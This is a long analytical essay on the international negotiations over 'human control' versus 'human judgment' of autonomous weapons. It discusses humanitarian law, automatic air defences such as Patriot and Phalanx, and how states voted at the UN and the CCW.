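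Suppose a scout had warned her at nine that families were arriving, and she had a working link to the drone but let the attack continue. A duty of control adds almost nothing here. The duty of precaution already required her to call off the attack if she could. Her state is responsible for her failure to do so, and a prosecutor may have a case against her if she knew that the drone would hit civilians.

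If the drone had no link, she could not have called off the attack after receiving the same warning. A court would then have to consider whether it was reasonable, at dawn, to use a weapon that she could not recall for six hours. It may have been if she had good grounds to think the valley would stay empty, and then neither she nor her state would have broken the existing rules. Ireland's draft paragraph would have led to a different answer, because it required people to retain the capacity to act on their judgment. Her state would have breached this duty by sending out a drone that nobody could stop, even if her forecast was sensible.

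Finally, suppose the link worked but nobody warned her. She could have stopped the drone but had no reason to. A duty to keep a link would not have saved the family. Tighter limits on time and area might have, and so might better testing if the drone often confused tractors with armoured vehicles.

A duty of control would thus make the clearest difference when the drone has no link, and even then it would mainly affect the state. A government worried about its liability therefore has some reason to resist a strict duty of control. The commander, however, would not become a war criminal merely because her army had broken the new rule. Prosecutors would still have to prove the mental element of a crime, such as an intention to attack civilians.

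### What a reasonable commander would expect

Courts judge whether an attack was disproportionate by the harm that could have been expected beforehand, not by the number of people who died. In the 2003 Galić case, which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine referred to this "reasonable military commander standard" in the afternoon debate of 1 September to show that criminal law already considers the anticipated effects of an attack.

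A simplified calculation shows how the standard works. Suppose that at dawn the commander had reports suggesting a one-in-fifty chance that refugees would use the valley road, and that the drone would kill ten people if they did. The expected harm is

1/50 × 10 = 0.2 deaths.

Courts do not calculate like this, and the law sets no figure at which harm becomes excessive. But they would weigh the military advantage she expected against something like the risk she faced at dawn, rather than the ten deaths discovered that evening.

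"Judgment" fits this way of thinking because it describes a person's decision under uncertainty, and a reasonable decision can turn out badly. "Control" may suggest that whoever had it must answer for the result. This is probably part of the legal appeal of "judgment", although this is again an inference. Several states did ask for language that reflects the standard.

The United States wanted the text to say that people consider the relevant factors "in good faith" and on "the information available at the time". It took this language from the expert group's 2019 report, and India supported including it. Israel preferred information "reasonably available" at the time, so that the assessment would be based on what the people making it actually knew. Canada was interested in referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" because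 the law does not require perfect prediction.

These qualifiers are sound, but they leave a difficulty that hardly arises with a rifle. They refer to the information available "at the time", and with a drone there may be two relevant times, hours apart. When the commander activated the drone at dawn, the expected harm was only 0.2 deaths. By nine o'clock she knew from the scout's report that the families were there, and the expected harm had risen to as many as ten deaths. On Norway's reading of the duty of constant care, nine o'clock is a relevant time too. A text that refers only to information available at activation would let her ignore the scout's report.

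What a commander knows can also differ from what she could have found out. If she switches off the drone's video feed to save battery power, she knows less about the valley. Under the standard in Galić, a court would at least consider whether she made reasonable use of the information available to her. Israel's explanation emphasises circumstances "actually known", which is more favourable to a commander who did not look.

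### Would control become a rule of its own?

The legal objection that governments raise most often is that "control" would become an independent obligation, on top of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Turkey made the argument from customary law. An unwritten rule becomes customary law only when states follow it consistently and believe that the law requires them to. Turkey's delegate said that state practice on autonomous weapons is still forming and that a freestanding requirement of human control does not yet meet this test. Turkey fully agreed with human control as a policy. The American delegate welcomed the point and added that states need a shared understanding of "control" and "judgment" because the terms have no legal status.

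Israel called control and human judgment "possible means" of supporting compliance and said that existing international humanitarian law (IHL) is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. Australia likewise described them as a means of complying with IHL, not as a distinct obligation. Czechia focuses on whether armed forces can use a system lawfully in the circumstances, not on whether it has autonomous functions.

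In one hypothetical case, a missile searches an empty stretch of sea for three hours without a link to its operators, then sinks an enemy warship. The commander chose the area with care, and there are no civilians within 100 kilometres. If control is only a means of complying with IHL, the missing link does not matter, because the attack complied. If a standalone rule required somebody to be able to intervene throughout, the same attack would be unlawful. Under such a rule, these governments would be accepting liability for attacks that harm nobody the law protects, so their objection is understandable.

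The concern also explains a dispute over the chair's draft, which said that states must use autonomous weapons in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". The United States feared this wording implied that control and judgment derive from other bodies of law and have a legal status there. It proposed "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to the wording of the convention's preamble. Israel wanted to refer to IHL alone. Brazil, Portugal and Bangladesh defended the broader wording because IHL is not the only law that applies in war. Norway thought the American version meant much the same as the draft.

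Supporters of control have two replies. The first is the ICRC's view that control over a weapon's effects is not a new rule. The second is Egypt's March proposal that control and judgment be "required" to ensure compliance with IHL. Egypt presented this as a compromise, since control would be mandatory but only as a means of meeting the existing obligation.

Egypt's distinction supports the objectors less than it seems to. If people always need control to comply with IHL, then every use without control is unlawful, and it hardly matters whether lawyers call control a rule or an instrument. If they can sometimes comply without it, Australia is right to insist that the measures depend on the circumstances. Which is true depends partly on what counts as control. The missile at sea had no link, but the commander limited its effects by choosing an empty area, so under the ICRC's approach it may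 well have been under control.

The other reply accepts that the text should add to the law. Ireland argued that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration when new weapons appear. The convention's Amended Protocol II, on mines, provides a precedent, since it contains specific duties that the principle of distinction does not spell out. The United States itself borrowed from that protocol for its proposal on deactivating autonomous weapons.

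So the CCW is a suitable place to make new rules, but the precedent does not show that states have already made a rule requiring control. Governments that accept a specific duty for mines know what they are accepting, whereas a bare requirement of "control" would leave later readers to work out what it requires. The objection is strong against presenting control as existing law when states do not agree that it is, but much weaker as a reason never to negotiate a duty of control openly.

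### Who would answer for a violation

Panama told the meeting that the concept of human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon violates IHL or amounts to a war crime. It rejected the complaint that the concept is new or vague, pointing to more than ten years of discussion. Colombia similarly said human responsibility is essential to establish who must answer for the use of these weapons.

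This argument goes too far when applied to states, because a state is responsible for what its army does whether or not anyone controlled the weapon after launch. It is stronger when applied to individuals. If nobody decided where a drone could fly or what it could attack, investigators may find many people who contributed to a massacre but nobody who chose to take the risk. A duty of control would require an identifiable person to set those limits and would probably leave a record that investigators could use.

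Sri Lanka's delegate developed the point through criminal law. She said that liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, and that if control becomes a purely technical exercise, it will be exceptionally difficult to hold a commander responsible for an algorithmic failure. She also wanted real-time control, to prevent gaps in legal responsibility.

The first part of this argument supports "judgment" at least as much as "control", and Sri Lanka wanted "human judgment" to come first. Intent and knowledge are states of mind. A commander who fires a munition at a column of people she knows are refugees is guilty of a war crime even if she cannot control it after launch. Another commander, watching her drone's video in real time, may strike a tractor that she sincerely believes is an armoured vehicle. She has far more control but may have committed no crime.

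Real-time control is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for criminal responsibility. It can still reduce the number of cases in which nobody is to blame, because an operator who sees the families and does nothing cannot claim she did not know. The hardest cases are failures that nobody intended or foresaw, which would not be war crimes whether the rule required "control" or "judgment". But a state that had accepted a specific duty to limit its weapons could be responsible for breaching it, and could discipline an officer who ignored the limits, without proof that the officer meant to kill civilians.

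## Automatic defences already in service

Many armed forces already own weapons that can shoot down a missile without a person's approval. One explanation for the dispute over wording is that governments want to keep these weapons and fear that a duty of "control" would demand something their crews cannot do. If so, governments that own them should tend to prefer "judgment" or "involvement" and object most to wording that requires people to act during an attack.

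### From detection to firing

Phalanx is an American gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Patriot, also American, fires missiles from the ground and protects a much larger area. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes the sequence that such weapons follow. Crews can usually run them in manual or automatic mode, and the mode determines what a person does at the end of the sequence.

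| Step | What the system does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Stores the zones where it may fire and the features of its targets | Set these limits and choose the mode |
| Detection and assessment | Finds an object by radar, works out its speed and course, and compares them with the stored data | Check the result against other information and the rules of engagement |
| Ranking | Puts several threats in order, using rules programmed in advance | In manual mode, choose among the targets it suggests |
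| Firing | Launches a missile or fires the gun | In manual mode, approve the shot; in automatic mode, stop it |

Some systems also send a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, known as "identification, friend or foe".

When a Patriot system is in automatic mode, its crew responds to a reported threat by putting it into "ready" status, after which it can fire without further human action. The two operators in the command post have only a few seconds to veto a shot. Bode and Watts argue that even where the rules require approval for each shot, the approval can become little more than a veto once the system works faster than its crew can think.

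### Twenty-nine seconds

Consider a missile that flies at 700 metres a second towards a ship whose radar detects it 20 kilometres away. It will hit the ship after

20,000 m ÷ 700 m/s ≈ 29 s.

The crew has less time than that, because the defence must destroy the missile before it gets too close. If it has to do so at least two kilometres out, the missile has 18 kilometres left to cover, which takes about 26 seconds. Bode and Watts report that several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper gun, take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. That leaves an officer about 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

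Twenty seconds may be enough to check one radar contact against a list of scheduled flights. If four missiles arrive together, however, she has five seconds for each. And if the missile flies so low that the radar first sees it at eight kilometres, the calculation becomes

(8,000 m − 2,000 m) ÷ 700 m/s − 6 s ≈ 3 s.

In automatic mode, the system fires without operator approval. If the target is already in range, the operator may have to notice a mistake and stop the shot within the six seconds the system takes to fire.

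These figures show why navies want an automatic mode, but the officer still has a good deal of influence before the attack. She can switch to automatic only when a raid is likely, and she can narrow the sector and the range of speeds that the system treats as hostile. This counts as "control" if the word includes limits set in advance, and most supporters of the term accept that it does.

### Who owns them

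The best available count comes from a dataset that Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen published in 2017 at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It covers 381 weapon systems and records their developers, reported users and the targeting tasks they can perform autonomously. According to Bode and Watts, the dataset includes 56 air defence systems, and SIPRI estimates that 89 states operate air defences. Another 2017 estimate, which they also cite, is that more than 45 states had 2,000 short-range systems on ships between them. Manufacturers had produced over 850 Phalanx guns by then.

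The figures are nine years old, and they show who owns such systems but not who runs them in automatic mode. Bode and Watts's own catalogue has similar limits. Its 28 systems have served in at least 60 states, but the information comes from manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. The rules crews follow when using the systems are mostly secret. Bode and Watts advise readers to treat the entries as indicative.

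Even by a rough count, too many states own automatic defences for ownership to explain their different positions. Egypt and Israel both operate Patriot, for example, but Egypt wanted binding measures of control while Israel wanted optional tools. Germany also operates Patriot and sought a compromise between the two positions. Brazil, which defends the word "control", also has air defences.

British policy is another awkward case, because the government promised "control" even though it knew that it had an automatic defence that was an exception. In November 2014 Lord Astor, the minister who had promised that British weapons would always be under human control, told Parliament that a person assessed every target in British operations. He said that people also acquired the targets themselves, except with a small number of defensive systems such as Phalanx, and that even with those systems a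 person had to authorise the release of weapons.

### Why a defensive purpose does not exempt a weapon

Governments that own such defences could protect them more directly by keeping them out of the definition of an autonomous weapon. The experts considered proposals that might have excluded them, based on what a system was designed for or its primary function, but did not adopt them. According to the United Nations transcript, on the last day of the September 2026 session the chair recorded the understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, including how a system engages its target.

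Under this understanding, a gun can still count as an autonomous weapon even if its makers intended it only to protect a ship. It presumably also counts if its crew normally runs it in manual mode, since it can still fire by itself. Limiting the gun to fast incoming objects does not exempt it either, since it still picks its own targets within that class.

Delegations had disagreed about the choice of verb three days earlier. Israel, which operates the Iron Dome missile defence, preferred to say that components work together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Its delegate said that this linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. The United Kingdom proposed keeping "can", and Norway, Canada, Belgium and others agreed, according to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 1 September. Israel's position fits the theory that owners try to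 protect the systems they have, but the British position does not, because "can" makes it harder to argue that Phalanx falls outside the definition. Japan, another Patriot operator, also supported "can".

Delegates also argued over adding "with lethal force". An interceptor that destroys a missile over the sea may kill nobody, so a strict lethality requirement could have excluded many defences. Israel and Greece welcomed the addition, while Belgium feared that it would leave out weapons with no inherent lethal capability. Japan thought it harmless because a separate subparagraph included systems whose use causes no loss of life. The chair later confirmed that the two parts should be read together, so any system with the described capability is covered.

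China gave the plainest defence of existing weapons in that morning's debate. The draft definition excluded a weapon if people had determined its specific target. Under a proposed change, they would also have had to determine "the moment of engagement". China's delegate objected that since the First World War armies had used weapons that activate passively, and that their operators cannot know the exact moment beforehand. The delegate presumably meant mines. China argued that the change would bring many weapons that are not autonomous under the definition.

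### Objections drawn from air defence

The characterisation covers automatic defences, so states that own them have a reason to watch the paragraphs on the human role closely. The best evidence that they do is that Singapore objected, on behalf of air defence crews, to Ireland's demand that people be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system".

Singapore's objection stopped short of rejecting "control". According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, its delegate welcomed Ireland's effort to link control with judgment and offered to work on technically feasible wording. The delegate called the air defence example hypothetical and did not mention any weapon that Singapore owns. Finland shared the concern and suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system". Without those words, a crew could apply its judgment by setting limits before switching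 to automatic.

Israel and Turkey also tried to allow for automatic functions. Israel asked that "measures implemented prior to use" be among the factors people consider, which suits a weapon whose crew does most of its work before an attack comes. Turkey defended autonomous functions within authorised limits, including "self-protection and navigation". Both positions protect the way automatic defences work, and a government could take either one and still accept the word "control".

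The deleted limit on the number of engagements is a harder case. A short calculation shows why Czechia worried about weapons that face many threats at once. Imagine that a ship's gun must stop after ten engagements until an officer reauthorises it, and that 12 missiles are approaching. If she needs five seconds to respond, the remaining two missiles come

5 s × 700 m/s = 3.5 km

closer in the meantime, which may be most of the distance left.

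Egypt and Norway had wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements, as had Portugal and Ireland, according to the ICRC. Nigeria called it a concrete safeguard and thought that deleting it would upset the balance of the text. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway accepted that "scale of operation", which stayed in the draft, already covered this, but it wanted the guidance to be as specific as possible. The ICRC also said the reference was not redundant.

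However, the limit threatened existing defences less than the calculation suggests. It specified no number, so a navy could have set a high one for a ship under attack and a low one for a drone sent to hunt vehicles. It also required only that users "can" limit the weapon's effects, and a crew able to stop its gun after any number of shots might well have met that requirement. According to the ICRC, the measures reflected what armed forces already do with autonomous weapons. Czechia's concern was at least as good a reason to add a sentence about missile defence as to remove the limit for every weapon.

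Bode and Watts mention a concern about how many targets an air defence system may engage before a person next intervenes, because the surroundings may change while it is on. For example, an airliner may enter the area after the first salvo. A limit on the number of engagements would make the crew check the area again before the system engaged more targets.

### Patriot in 2003

The way crews have used air defences gives reason to question the claim that people remain in control of them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 in early April, killing three airmen. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the operation. Between the two incidents, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery.

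The Tornado's crew died even though people had a chance to prevent the shot. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were based on the many such missiles in the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. The operators queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, three times as long as the ship's officer in the time budget above, and they launched.

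Bode and Watts give several reasons why the minute did not help. The US Army knew before the war that the classification software was not fully reliable, but it treated this as a technical fault it would soon fix and did not explain it properly to crews. It had also become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced training and used less experienced crews. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

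This was a failure of judgment as much as of control. The crew could have held its fire, but it lacked the information and experience to see why it should. A rule that required only a human decision before launch would not have saved the Tornado, whether the rule called that decision "control", "judgment" or "involvement".

### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue more broadly that decades of using such systems have created an unspoken norm that makes a very small human role in particular attacks seem acceptable. The norm developed as armed forces gave machines more tasks with each upgrade, operators became supervisors, and others came to see the result as normal. A future treaty might then require "meaningful human control", but its parties might use a crew with six seconds to object as their standard for what is meaningful.

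People arguing about autonomous weapons sometimes treat existing systems as examples of adequate human control. Lord Astor considered Phalanx compatible with human oversight because somebody authorises the release of weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to function "within the bounds of meaningful human control". The ICRC and Ireland defended stricter wording in 2026 by saying that existing practice already met it. That argument is a sensible way to reassure governments, but it also makes existing practice the standard.

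The evidence that practice has lowered the standard is weaker than the evidence that human supervision often works badly. An unspoken norm is hard to observe, and the US military's response to the Patriot incidents is partly evidence against such a change. It required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing, even though this largely took the system "out of the fight", since ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a check. Commanders who thought a minimal human role was appropriate would be unlikely to have accepted that loss. Bode and Watts acknowledge some tactical changes but think these left the larger trend towards automation intact.

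Their other cases are also less clearly about automation. They examine three airliners that air defences shot down: an Iranian one in 1988, a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one over Tehran in 2020. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* disregarded instruments that correctly showed the airliner's movements. In 2020 an Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse them. If they are right, people in both cases had more control than an automatic mode allows and made a terrible decision under pressure.

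Bode and Watts would reply that poor displays, little time and scarce information made these errors likely, and that blaming "human error" hides this. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output. They call these conditions of control, but an American official could fairly call them conditions of good judgment. The study is a strong argument for specifying what operators must know, but it gives little reason to prefer either word. It counts against relying on "involvement" alone, because Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use more important than work done during research and development.

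### Are missile defences a special case?

The campaign gave sensible reasons for treating Phalanx and Iron Dome leniently. Both systems operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. An incoming missile is plainly a military objective, and it has no crew. If a ship's gun destroys one over open water, there may be no risk to civilians to weigh against the military advantage. Everyone on the ship could die if the gun had to wait for a person to confirm the shot.

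These reasons are strongest for a short-range gun at sea. The failures that Bode and Watts examine in detail all involved other systems, which protect larger areas and can also shoot down aircraft, in skies that friendly or civilian pilots were using. There, the lawfulness of a shot depends on whether the object is a missile, which is what the Patriot crew got wrong. The same battery may be safe to operate automatically over an empty desert but dangerous beside a busy air route.

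The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 shows that a government can make special arrangements for defences without relying on the choice between "control", "judgment" and "involvement". It exempts some operator-supervised defences from the usual senior approval but still requires that their design allow appropriate human judgment. A treaty could similarly impose a general duty of control and state separately what crews must do when they have only seconds. An exemption for any system aimed at missiles would be too broad, though, because the battery that shot down the Tornado fired after its computer had classified the aircraft as a missile. The exemption would also have to depend on what other aircraft might be in the area.

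## Military capability and the division among states

The weapons that armies hope to build next might explain the choice of words, although existing defences do not. On this view, states that can build autonomous weapons want permissive rules and the others want strict ones. Journalists covering the Geneva talks often assume this. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) contrasts around 100 countries that backed regulation with "big arms-producing nations" that opposed it, such as the United States, Russia and Israel. According to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, countries that have acquired the technology are reluctant to accept limits on it, as with nuclear weapons.

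### What a rule would cost

The reasoning is that militarily stronger states have more to give up under a rule, so weaker states gain if the rule binds both. Suppose a large country has 1,000 drones that can attack without a radio link, and its smaller neighbour has 100. If both obey a rule that forbids such attacks, the large country loses its lead of 900, so the neighbour has good reason to propose the rule.

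Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, explains in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) why autonomy is harder to regulate than earlier weapons. He favours regulation and belongs to a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sauer points out that blinding lasers, which states banned under the CCW, were a niche weapon that armies could give up with little military loss. Armies could also partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Autonomy, however, could improve almost any weapon. It lets a drone keep attacking when the enemy jams its link, lets one operator run dozens of systems, and removes the delay between a distant operator's command and the weapon's response. Sauer thinks this gain in speed is arguably the main motive for autonomy.

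His other reason is that diplomats had no established vocabulary for how people and machines should divide the work of finding and attacking targets. Arms control has often worked by defining a type of hardware, counting it and capping the number. This method does not suit autonomy, because nobody can tell by looking at a weapon how far it depends on a person, so states have to agree on the division of work instead.

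Compliance with rules on autonomous weapons is hard to inspect. If a militarily strong state follows a rule, a rival might secretly restore the forbidden function with a software update. A strong state that expects this has more reason to refuse a strict rule. But a strong state that plans to interpret the rule loosely can accept strict wording without giving up much, since others will struggle to prove a violation. A government's acceptance of strict wording is therefore weak evidence that it will give up any military capability.

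The gap between strong and weak states may not last either, so what a state expects to be able to build may matter as much as what it can build now. Sauer argues that the great powers have an interest in rules because others can copy or steal the software at almost no cost. He cites data showing that 38 countries already had armed drones. A government that expects to lose its lead soon might give it up in return for a rule that also binds latecomers. A country that expects to catch up has an incentive to resist such a rule, and Sauer says that India sees a chance to overtake the leading militaries.

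### Four years of votes

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another in October 2026.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
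| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) gives the 2023 total, and CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists the opponents. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

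Small changes in the vote totals mean little, because many of them probably reflect which delegates were in the room. In 2023, 164 states voted in favour in committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and 152 did so in the Assembly some weeks later. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports 156 votes in favour in committee in 2025, and the total then rose to 164 in the Assembly.

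The resolutions also called for different steps. The first requested states' views and a report from the Secretary-General. The second led to informal consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The third called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 resolution called for negotiations, so a state could support the first resolution and oppose this one without contradicting itself.

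The votes allow a rough test of the capability claim. Sauer names seven states with technologically advanced militaries that attach great value to autonomy: the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), Israel and Australia. In December 2025 three of the seven voted against the resolution, as did three of the other 186 UN members:

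3 ÷ 7 ≈ 43%, against 3 ÷ 186 ≈ 1.6%.

This large difference supports the claim, but the group has only seven members, and four of them did not vote against. In 2023 and 2024 Russia was the only one that did. The United States voted in favour in 2023, according to Arab News Japan's *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023), and in 2024 it neither opposed nor abstained. It cannot have become much more capable between the 2024 and 2025 votes, but the resolution had moved closer to negotiations and the United States had a new president.

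India moved the other way. It voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024, but in 2025 it neither voted against it nor abstained. The prospect of catching up may have made India wary of rules, but that prospect probably still existed in 2025, so it doesn't easily explain the change.

The opponents also include states with little military capability. Arab News Japan describes all four opponents of 2023 as actively looking to use AI for military purposes. That is plausible for Russia and India, but Mali's interest in such weapons would not give it Russia's capability. Burundi also has little capability. North Korea is harder to classify because it boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo shortly before the November 2026 conference.

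A fuller test would compare every state's position with its arms exports, military spending and weapons programmes. It would also have to treat a state's position on a treaty separately from its choice of words, because the two often do not match, even among Sauer's seven states.

| State | Vote in December 2025 | Preferred or accepted wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | "Human judgment" |
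| Israel | Against | "Human judgment" |
| Russia | Against | "Human control", in forms each state chooses |
| China | Abstained | "Human control" as the core of the rule |
| United Kingdom | In favour or absent | "Involvement" at home, judgment and "measures of control" in Geneva |
| France | In favour or absent | Control over a weapon's effects, by measures that depend on context |
| Australia | In favour or absent | Control as a means of complying with IHL |

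Of the four states that did not support the resolution, two speak of "control" and two prefer "judgment". Whether a state has an advanced military therefore helps to predict its vote, but hardly its choice of term.

### Who is ready to negotiate

A government commits itself to little by voting in New York, and to somewhat more by saying it is ready to negotiate on a particular text. In September 2025, 42 states (39 CCW parties and the observers Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand) said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text as it then stood. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which it read on their behalf, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and noted growing convergence around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By August 2026 the number had risen to over 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, according to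 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The campaign also counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument of some kind.

The 39 parties included Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, which all have substantial arms industries. But France was the only one of Sauer's seven among them. The states that take the lead are mostly smaller military powers. Austria introduced the 2025 resolution with 30 co-sponsors, none of them among the seven. Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

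These states had a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state may propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees, a negotiating conference follows. With 128 parties, a majority is

128 ÷ 2 + 1 = 65,

and the campaign had counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate. They nevertheless settled in November for another mandate by consensus.

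One plausible reason, based on the capability argument, is that weaker states gain from a rule only if stronger states accept it, and a conference called over the objections of Russia and the United States might produce a treaty that neither joins. Other possible reasons are that a majority of one could easily be lost, and that a government willing to negotiate by consensus has not promised to support a conference that others oppose.

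In early October 2026 the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The ICRC and campaigners wanted to finish within one year. The timetable matters because a state with a lead in military capability can use it for as long as the talks last.

### China and Russia

Capable states don't always choose permissive words as the United States does. China calls for human control while developing weapons with considerable autonomy. Its substantive proposals, however, are more permissive than its wording. Mako argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that China's five-part test for prohibited weapons leaves out many emerging systems, including many that China is developing.

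China also says it will support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", which according to Mako means after states agree on definitions and scope. China can block such an agreement under the consensus rule, so it can largely decide when conditions are ripe. It abstained in all four votes. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", The Times of Israel reports.

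The Chinese case therefore weakens the claim that military capability shapes a state's choice of words, but not the claim that it shapes the state's interests. A capable state can accept a strict word if it keeps the prohibition narrow and leaves the date of any treaty open.

Russia also accepts the word "control", but it and Belarus were the only states to vote against all four resolutions. In a 2019 working paper that Sauer quotes, Russia argued that faithful implementation of existing law can address concerns about these weapons. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, so a new rule could immediately restrict its forces.

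Russia's stated objection in 2023 was about the forum. According to the United Nations, the Russian delegate told the First Committee that the resolution sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW, particularly the expert group. This was a reasonable concern about a text that opened a parallel discussion in New York. The concern explains Russia's 2025 vote less well, because that year's resolution asked the CCW parties to finish the expert group's work, although it also encouraged exchanges elsewhere. Military capability explains Russia's consistency better than the forum alone does.

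### Pakistan and Ukraine

Pakistan has a large army and nuclear weapons, yet it signed the 2025 statement and wants the rules to require that people be able to act on their judgments. It looks like an exception if states are divided by whether they have advanced militaries, but less so if what matters is a state's position relative to its likely enemy. Pakistan's main rival, India, has a larger economy and, according to Sauer, hopes to use autonomy to close the gap with the leading powers. In the drone example, Pakistan would be the neighbour with 100 drones. This explanation is an inference, because Pakistan's delegates justify their position by the need for an ability to act, not by rivalry with India.

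Russian jamming can cut the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot, and Ukraine's defence industry is pushing to develop autonomous swarms. A strict rule would take useful weapons from Ukraine's army in the middle of a war. Ukraine would gain if the rule also bound Russia, but Russia opposes new rules and Ukraine could hardly count on it to comply.

Ukraine has nevertheless taken part in defining the human role. In September 2026, it cited the standard of the reasonable military commander in defending a definition based on the effects people could anticipate. A Ukrainian commander could meet such a standard when using a drone that loses its link, if she had good reason to expect it to hit only military targets. Reliance on autonomy may therefore lead a state to argue for a workable definition of "control" rather than oppose the word.

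Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained in the 2024 vote, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. All six are close to Russia and most are not leading weapons developers, which suggests that fear of attack affects votes independently of capability. Finland and Norway are exceptions, since both border Russia and signed the 2025 statement. By December 2025, Poland was the only one of the six still abstaining, although the war had not ended.

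### France and Germany

France and Germany build advanced weapons and still accept compromise wording. Both signed the 2025 statement. In October 2026 France was among 50 countries that called it urgent to establish human control over the use of force, according to Excélsior.

One possible reason is that they expect to give up little under the compromise. France thinks the restrictions should depend on context, and Germany did not want language that implied constant direct control. Under such a rule, a French frigate could keep its missile defences on automatic. Sauer would also count this as human control for short periods in open sea, but he thinks an informed person should trigger every shot from an AI-enabled gun on a tank in a city. If a government plans to build mainly weapons that a rule would permit, its capability gives it no reason to oppose the rule.

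This makes the capability theory more accurate but harder to test. The theory now depends on how much a particular rule would interfere with a state's plans, which armed forces keep largely secret. Researchers then risk circular reasoning, such as inferring from France's support for a text that the text must interfere little with France's plans. To avoid this, they would need evidence about specific programmes that the text would forbid or permit.

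### Human control over nuclear weapons

The same governments have also taken positions on human control over nuclear weapons. The United States accepted human control over nuclear decisions in 2022, and again in a statement with China in November 2024, so it does not object to the word "control" itself, even for its most powerful weapons.

A state's interests differ between nuclear and conventional weapons. Neither the United States nor China is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so each could promise human control over nuclear launches without giving up a weapon it wanted. Each also benefits if the other keeps that promise. Speed also matters less in the nuclear case. A leader deciding whether to launch may have only minutes, but the officer facing a missile attack on her ship had about 20 seconds. States often build autonomy into conventional weapons so that they can act faster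 than a person can.

"Control" also has a different meaning in the nuclear promise. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so human control over the decision to use one can only mean that a person decides beforehand. This is close to what American officials call "judgment" when they discuss autonomous weapons. The nuclear promise does not require anyone to supervise the weapon in flight.

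States' positions on human control depend heavily on what people must control, as a UN General Assembly vote in December 2025 shows. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mexico had proposed the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

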